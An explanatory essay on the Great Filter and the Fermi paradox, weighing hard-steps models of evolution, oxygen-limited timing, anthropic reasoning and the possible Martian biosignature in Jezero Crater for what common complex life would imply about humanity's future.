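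In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) looks for the Great Filter, the improbable step or steps that would explain why we see no other civilisations. He gives two signs that an evolutionary step was very improbable: it happened only once, and it took a very long time even after its prerequisites were in place. He considers the evolution of eukaryotes from prokaryotes an excellent candidate because, by his count, it took 1.8 billion years and happened only once. He also names multicellular organisms as a strong candidate, but biologists think multicellular life arose independently more than 40 times, so it does not show the first sign.

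Only one lineage of eukaryotes survives, but others may have died out. Mills and colleagues, drawing on work by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, illustrate this with an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which separately acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had widely believed that eukaryotes did this only once, more than a billion years ago, in the lineage that led to land plants. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that eukaryotes had acquired photosynthesis this way twice. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling early fossils may likewise come from separate mergers of bacteria and archaea. However, *Paulinella* was already a eukaryote when it took in its bacterium, so it had an easier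 task than the first host.

The first successful lineage may also have prevented others from following. Bacteria have evolved at least two ways of harvesting light. One model suggests that both survive because each works best where the other does poorly, and that each keeps out newcomers of its own kind. Early eukaryotes could have excluded later ones in the same way. *Breath-giving cooperation* objects that even failed newcomers should have left some trace in the tree of life, and biologists have found none. This is evidence against partly developed eukaryotes surviving today, but a lineage that died out completely would leave no trace in living genomes. The single known origin is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that complex life is improbable, though there is little direct evidence for extinct rivals.

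The second sign, a long delay, can also mislead. Six years before he applied this sign to eukaryotes, Bostrom had pointed out that oxygen breathing evolved late even though it wasn't difficult to evolve. Breathing oxygen was useless until the air contained some. Microbes were virtually certain to produce more oxygen eventually than rocks and other gases could absorb, but it took them hundreds of millions of years.

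Eukaryotes may also have had to wait for oxygen. Mills and colleagues report that the air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. The common ancestor of living eukaryotes probably used oxygen to respire and to make steroids, and would have needed between 0.001% and 0.4% of today's level. If life began 3.8 billion years ago and eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago, about 1.6 billion of those 2 billion years passed before there was enough oxygen. The remaining 400 million years is still a long time, but it is much weaker evidence than 2 billion years would be that eukaryotes arose by a rare accident.

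Oxygen is a weaker explanation for when animals appeared. Animals need perhaps 0.1% to 1% of today's level, and by some estimates the air had that much hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. An experiment with "snowflake" yeast, which grows in many-celled clusters, suggests that a little oxygen might have hindered the evolution of large size more than no oxygen at all. The clusters evolved to be much larger with no oxygen or with 72% of today's level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27%. But the ancestors of animals probably had beating hairs that could have drawn oxygen in, so the yeast results may not apply to them.

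Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the air did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago. So intelligent land animals like us could not have lived during the first 91% of the Earth's history, however easily they might have evolved.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter made a more general argument from timing. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life. Carter assumed that evolution and the ageing of stars were independent, so he saw no reason for them to take similar lengths of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should probably find ourselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that only a few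 lucky planets produce it in time.

Carter attributed the luck to hard steps, which he defines in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose n such steps must happen in order, and each has a small constant chance λ of happening per year once the previous one is complete. The probability of finishing them all by time t is roughly

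P(t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Among planets that complete all n steps before their habitable period T ends, the probability of having finished by time t is P(t)/P(T). The λs cancel, leaving (t/T)ⁿ, so the difficulty of the steps doesn't affect their timing. On average, step m happens at time mT/(n + 1), so the steps divide the habitable period evenly, with an equal gap between the last step and the end of the period.

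For example, suppose planets stay habitable for 5 billion years and life must complete two steps that would normally take 100 billion and 10,000 billion years. Life completes both on only about one planet in 80,000. On those planets, the steps happen on average after 1.7 and 3.3 billion years, even though the second is a hundred times harder than the first.

The number of hard steps can be estimated from how much time life on Earth has left. Carter originally thought it had about 5 billion years, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models cut that to about 1 billion, and estimates rose to between four and six. More recent work may lower them again. If the biosphere has 1.9 billion years left, at the top of the range Mills and colleagues give, the formula suggests about two. Graham, Halevy and Abbot, who argue for a longer future in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the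 terrestrial biosphere* (2024), note that even one hard step could make intelligent life extremely rare, because there is no limit to how improbable a hard step can be.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reversed Carter's approach. They chose the steps in advance and used their dates to estimate how long each would normally take. They assumed that the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will stay so for another billion years. They dated life to 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion and human intelligence to roughly the present. Before looking at the dates, they gave equal weight to every order of magnitude for each step's expected time, from 10^-14 to 10^10 billion years. They then corrected for a selection effect, since we could only observe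 a history in which every step had happened in time.

The table shows how much probability they gave to fairly easy evolution before and after taking the dates into account.

| Steps included | Chance of success above 1%: before | Chance of success above 1%: after | Chance of success above 1 in a trillion: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, eukaryotes | 42% | 4.1% | 27% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 5.9% |
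| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The first row matters most for Darling's argument, because complex life doesn't have to be intelligent. That row is also the least certain. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for a wide range of possible dates for both steps, the 4.1% rose to 16%.

The dates are evidence against very fast evolution, but they are about equally compatible with a step that normally takes a trillion years and one that takes a billion times longer. The extremely small chances come from the initial assumption that such long times were possible. If the longest allowed time in the three-step version were about 16 billion years, there would be a 50% probability that the chance of success is above 1%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call limits that low unrealistic, because a step that needs many rare things to coincide could take almost any length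 of time. That is a fair reason to include extreme values in the calculation, but it doesn't show how much weight they deserve. The weighting matters to Darling's case because the galaxy would have many living worlds if the chance were one in a thousand, but would be almost empty if it were one in a trillion.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that a second, independent origin of life or of eukaryotes would rule out extreme improbability for that step. Their result would also change under the self-indication assumption, another way of reasoning about our own existence. It favours theories in proportion to how many observers they predict, and so favours easy evolution. They set it aside partly because it also makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain without any astronomical evidence.

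One of their predictions can be tested. Red dwarfs can last a trillion years, which would give hard steps far more time to occur. If planets around red dwarfs were as habitable as ours, nearly all observers should live there. Since we don't, the model implies that something makes those planets at least 10,000 times less suitable.

### Environmental change as an alternative

Carter had rejected fast evolution because he could think of no reason for our arrival to have been delayed. In *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio objected that the similar timescales did not necessarily mean civilisations were rare. He suggested that complex life on land could not emerge until an ozone layer had formed, and that the layer's growth may be linked to the star's development.

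Mills and colleagues develop this kind of objection much further in a February 2025 paper in Science Advances. They propose that there may be no hard steps. In their account, each major change happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and humans came late because the air became breathable late. They offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's model but don't claim to have disproved that model.

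Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of this idea. In their model, two late steps couldn't happen until oxygen had risen and vertebrates had reached land. This made fast evolution much more likely, but the model still gave a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligent life is below one in a trillion. An environmental delay can explain why a step came late even if it wasn't hard, but the delay isn't evidence that the step was easy.

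The economist Robin Hanson, who coined the term "Great Filter", replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He accepts that any particular step might have waited for the right conditions, but says they haven't explained why the major steps are spread roughly evenly, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time life has left. If there were no hard steps, he thinks this timing would be "a remarkable coincidence".

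The spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Carter's model predicts equal gaps only as an average over many planets. On a single planet with five hard steps, the standard deviation should be about 85% of the average gap, so the Earth's gaps are more regular than the model predicts. Hanson and others had also proposed even spacing as a test of whether a step was hard, which may have influenced the choice of candidates.

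Hanson's other point is harder to answer. A planet may get only one chance at some conditions, such as its mass, its composition or its distance from its star. He calls these "try-once" steps, and they could make complex life rare even if no biological step is hard. Mills and colleagues accept that on planets with a different starting composition, oxygen might build up too late or never. If so, their theory moves the difficulty from biology back to geology, where Ward and Brownlee had put much of it. Complex life would then evolve readily on planets like the Earth, and how common it is would depend on how many such planets there are.

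In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the two hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to read it, and in living cells the code also specifies that machinery, so the two had to develop together. The origins of eukaryotes and animals didn't pose this problem, although they allow that those steps may be difficult for other reasons. If they are right about the genetic code, microbes themselves are rare, and Darling, Ward and Brownlee are all wrong to think them common. But they offer the idea as a conjecture and do not estimate how improbable either step is.

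Observations of other planets could help decide between these views. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common in the air of older Earth-like planets. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers might find many planets whose air shows signs of microbes but very few with much oxygen. Plentiful oxygen would support Darling's view of the conditions that animals need. It wouldn't show that eukaryotes had evolved, because it could come from bacteria alone, as it did on the early Earth.

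## What common complex life would imply about the Great Filter

If complex life is as common as Darling thinks, the Great Filter that explains why we see no other civilisations may still be ahead of us, which would be bad news for humanity.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The question is hard to answer because a civilisation wouldn't need long to fill the galaxy. Bostrom imagines probes, run by artificial intelligence, that land on a planet, mine it for materials, build copies of themselves and send the copies on to other stars. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes could reach every planet in the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across, within a couple of million years. At a hundredth, they would need perhaps twenty million. Some planets are billions of years older than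 the Earth, so any civilisations there have had enough time to do this. Most of them might prefer to stay at home, but a single civilisation that sent out probes could fill the galaxy.

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads across the universe. They include self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled organisms and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is at the eighth step, and the ninth is colonisation. Biologists have plausible stories for each past step, and technological optimists have one for the last. But if every step were as easy as these stories suggest, we should see colonists, so at least one step must be much less likely than it looks. The easier the past steps were, the more of the filter must lie ahead of us.

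A future filter would have to be extremely reliable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, point out that it would hardly help explain the silence if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves. Suppose one in a thousand of the 90 million suitable planets estimated earlier produces a civilisation. Of those 90,000 civilisations, 900 would survive. If only one in a million survived, the expected number of survivors would be 0.09, and an empty galaxy would be no surprise. Hanson thought nuclear war or ecological disaster could conceivably be that deadly, though he considered it unlikely. Even then, most of the filter would remain unexplained, because he was trying to explain the silence of the whole visible universe.

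Bostrom rules out several candidates for the Great Filter. Some civilisations would escape asteroids and supervolcanoes by luck, and a collapse like Rome's only causes a delay of a few centuries or millennia. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that almost every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always ruins it.

Bostrom lists destructive superintelligence as a possible catastrophe, but it poorly explains why we see no alien civilisations. A system able to destroy its makers might go on to colonise space itself, and Hanson counts machine intelligences among the likely colonists. We would then expect to see the machines instead. The explanation works only if such systems usually stay where they were built or destroy themselves as well. This objection doesn't make superintelligence any less dangerous to us.

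### Why finding life would be bad news

Bostrom hoped Mars would be sterile. If life had arisen twice in one solar system, it must have arisen millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the Great Filter. Martian microbes would still leave many later steps as candidates. A multicellular organism would rule out some of those too, and the fossil of something like a vertebrate would mean most of the filter was very probably still ahead of us.

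Hanson's essay appeared before either *Rare Earth* or *Life Everywhere*, and Bostrom's mentions neither book. The implication for the Great Filter is inferred from Darling's thesis, and he may never have drawn it himself. He worried that *Rare Earth* would discourage the public, but by Bostrom's reasoning, Ward and Brownlee's view that complex life is rare is more comforting than Darling's.

Suppose there is a single filter, and someone assigns a 25% probability to each of four possible locations for it. The complex-life row covers both a shortage of suitable planets and the difficulty of complex life evolving from microbes, so Darling has to be right about both to rule out that location.

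| Place of the filter | At the start | If microbes are common | If complex life is common | If both claims are only moderately supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 25% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Complex life | 25% | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Intelligence | 25% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Future | 25% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

The second column of figures corresponds to Ward and Brownlee's view that microbes are common, and the third to Darling's. Accepting Darling's view therefore doubles the probability of a future filter.

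The actual shift should be smaller, because a book's argument can't rule out a step the way a discovery could. The last column assumes that the arguments for common microbes and for common complex life each halve the weight on the step they concern. The probability of a future filter then rises from 25% to 33%. Discoveries that cut both weights a hundredfold would raise it to 49.5%. Darling's argument is much closer to halving the weights, because nobody knows how often microbes evolve into anything like animals.

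The filter may also consist of several steps. Hanson suggested about eleven: nine biological steps, getting the right planet, and humanity not destroying itself soon. If each step lets through one case in a hundred, together they let through one in 10^22, which is about one over Bostrom's estimate of the number of stars in the observable universe. Our chance of passing the last step is then 1%. If two of the biological steps are easy, the other nine steps must let through an average of about one case in 280 to give the same total, and our chance falls to about 0.36%. On this even split, the outlook is very poor even if Darling is wrong. Hanson stressed that the split need not be even, and he most wanted to know how much of the filter falls on the last step.

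Being alone in the galaxy wouldn't guarantee our safety. Bostrom accepts that intelligent life could be extremely unlikely to evolve and also unlikely to survive once it has.

### Intelligence as the rare step

Complex life could be common while civilisations are rare, and the Rare Earth equation has no term for intelligence. Hanson reports that biologists such as George Gaylord Simpson and Ernst Mayr thought astronomers were far too optimistic about intelligence evolving, since tool use on the human scale has evolved only once on Earth.

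The fact that only one species on Earth has built a technological civilisation is weaker evidence that such species are hard to evolve than it sounds, because the first one on any planet will always find that it has no predecessors. Large brains don't look especially improbable either. Hanson notes that brain size relative to body size has grown fairly steadily in both mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out. If large brains needed some rare breakthrough, it probably came before the last common ancestor of mammals and birds, which lived about 300 million years ago. He suggests that the rare step may have been a capacity for language, which is also one of the two hard steps that Prokopenko and colleagues propose.

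The hard-steps dispute leaves the difficulty of intelligence unsettled, but the example doesn't depend on the 50–50 split. Showing that complex life is common multiplies the probabilities of rare intelligence and a future filter by the same factor. Someone who started with 45% on intelligence and 5% on the future would end with 90% and 10%. Accepting Darling's thesis would still double the probability of a future filter, but rare intelligence would remain much more likely.

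### Civilisations we may have missed

Astronomers have not searched very thoroughly for signals from other civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that someone with our equipment could detect humanity's radio leakage from about 18 parsecs (60 light years) away. A deliberate beam, like the Arecibo message, might be detectable from somewhere between 30 and 1,470 parsecs. Most of the galaxy is much further away.

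Radio silence is weak evidence about how many civilisations there are. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, the probability that we are alone in the galaxy is 52% before considering any observations. Finding no civilisation within 18 parsecs raises it only to 57%. The absence of settlers raises it to 99.6%, but this assumes that some civilisations would have been able and willing to spread. A survey of 100,000 other galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. Given this result and cautious assumptions about how many civilisations could ever do that, the probability that we are alone is 66%.

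Hanson considered several ways in which civilisations might exist without our noticing. One is that travel between the stars may be much harder than it looks. This would stop us from colonising the galaxy in the future, but we would still have a good chance of surviving in our own solar system. The "future" row of the table includes this possibility as well as extinction, so 50% in that row would not mean a 50% chance of extinction.

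The zoo hypothesis holds that advanced civilisations deliberately leave us alone. Hanson thought they would need remarkable coordination to make nearly everything we can see look untouched, because a single dissenter could reveal the others. By one estimate he cites, the energy of one star might power an intermittent signal detectable across the universe. Bostrom doesn't think anyone can conclusively rule out the hypothesis, but he considers other explanations more plausible.

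### How uncertainty changes the argument

Sandberg and colleagues object more fundamentally that an empty galaxy isn't surprising. In their example, nine made-up factors are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints, 0.1 each, gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability of its having none is about 4 × 10^-44. But if each factor can fall anywhere in its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

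The real uncertainties are far wider. Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life arises a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. In their model, the average number of detectable civilisations per galaxy is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. When they account for the fact that we have detected none, the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by at most a factor of about two. The silence mostly suggests that life is rare, and is very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. Equal starting probabilities, like those in the example, hide this difference.

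However, Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if our uncertainty about the past steps fell below seven orders of magnitude. Firm evidence that complex life is common would reduce that uncertainty considerably. Evidence that microbes are common might not, because the model's life term covers only life that can evolve much further, and some microbes may have genetic systems that never lead to complex life. Darling's disagreement with Ward and Brownlee about complex life therefore matters more here than their agreement that microbes are common.

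The silent sky is evidence against common complex life, unless intelligence is rare or civilisations are hard to see. It could therefore change the mind of a reader who finds Darling persuasive but has no firm evidence that he is right. Suppose that, before considering the silence, the reader thinks there is a 90% chance that Darling is right and a 1% chance of a future filter strong enough to explain the silence. Suppose also that the galaxy would certainly be silent if Darling were wrong. Given the silence, Darling is then about eleven times more likely to be wrong (10%) than to be right with the filter ahead (90% × 1% = 0.9%).

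### Katja Grace's argument for a late filter

The self-indication assumption, which favours theories that predict many observers, instead makes a late filter more likely. Katja Grace applied it to the filter in *SIA doomsday* (2010). Her example has three planets and three stages of life, with our civilisation at the middle stage. The filter stops all but one planet, and it can come before the first stage, between the first and second, or between the second and third. In the first two cases only one planet reaches our stage, but in the last all three do. If the three cases start out equally likely, the assumption makes the odds 1:1:3, and the probability of a late filter rises from a third to 60%. With 90 million planets instead of three, a late filter would be almost certain.

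Anyone who reasons like this hardly needs Darling's evidence, because the assumption already favours a galaxy where many planets reach our stage. But the assumption is contentious, as Grace (2010) says in the thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*. The thesis compares three rival principles, at most one of which can be correct. Two of them reliably imply that people have underestimated the risk of extinction. The third, the self-sampling assumption, treats us as a random pick from the observers who actually exist, and it gives different results with some parameters.

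Even the self-indication assumption may not imply doom. Civilisations that get past any future filter might run vast numbers of simulations of people like us. Because the assumption favours worlds with more people like us, simulated or not, it would favour worlds where such civilisations exist. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises this kind of objection. In a discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, one contributor reported that the implication of doom disappeared once the model included simulations.

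### The possible biosignature on Mars

Evidence from Mars could do more than any of these arguments to show whether life starts easily. NASA's Perseverance rover has sampled a mudstone in Neretva Vallis, a channel that once fed water into Jezero Crater. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rock contains organic carbon and "leopard spots" 0.2 to 1 millimetre across. The spots have dark rims containing iron phosphate, probably vivianite, and paler cores containing iron sulphide, probably greigite. On Earth, microbes can produce both minerals when they use iron or sulphate to break down organic matter.

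Hurowitz and colleagues first tried to explain the spots without life. Ordinary reactions with organic compounds can convert iron into the form found in the spots at 10 to 80 °C. The sulphide is harder to explain this way. Without microbes, organic matter turns sulphate into sulphide extremely slowly below 150 to 200 °C, and the rock shows no clear sign of having been that hot. Sulphide could have seeped in from a distant volcanic source, but the rover had seen no evidence of one in the areas it had explored. Hurowitz and colleagues call the spots a "potential biosignature", a feature that life could explain but that needs more data before anyone can say whether life produced it.

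That was still the case in early December 2026. In June, Eos' *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars* reported large, intact carbon-based molecules in two mudstones from the same outcrop, including the one with the leopard spots. Meteorites also contain such molecules, and Adrian Broz, one of the researchers, said it was unclear where or how these had originated.

A firm answer probably requires studying the rock on Earth, but in 2025 NASA ended its earlier plan to collect the samples. *NASA’s New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026) gives the last estimate for that plan as about $11 billion, with the samples arriving in 2040. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that a new NASA team will start work in January 2027 and aims to recommend an approach by the end of that year. China plans to launch a mission in 2028 and bring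 back samples from Mars in 2031.

Bostrom's argument needs life that arose independently, so even proof of ancient Martian microbes would not be enough. Impacts can knock rocks from one planet to another, and such rocks might have carried microbes between Mars and Earth. Life on both planets would then have a single origin, and Hanson points out that we would have learned little about how easily life starts. He would want Martian life to be different enough from ours to suggest a separate origin. Mineral spots can't show that, so researchers would need other evidence, such as preserved molecules unlike those that life on Earth uses.

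If the microbes did prove to be independent, the probability of a future filter in the example would rise from 25% to about 33%.
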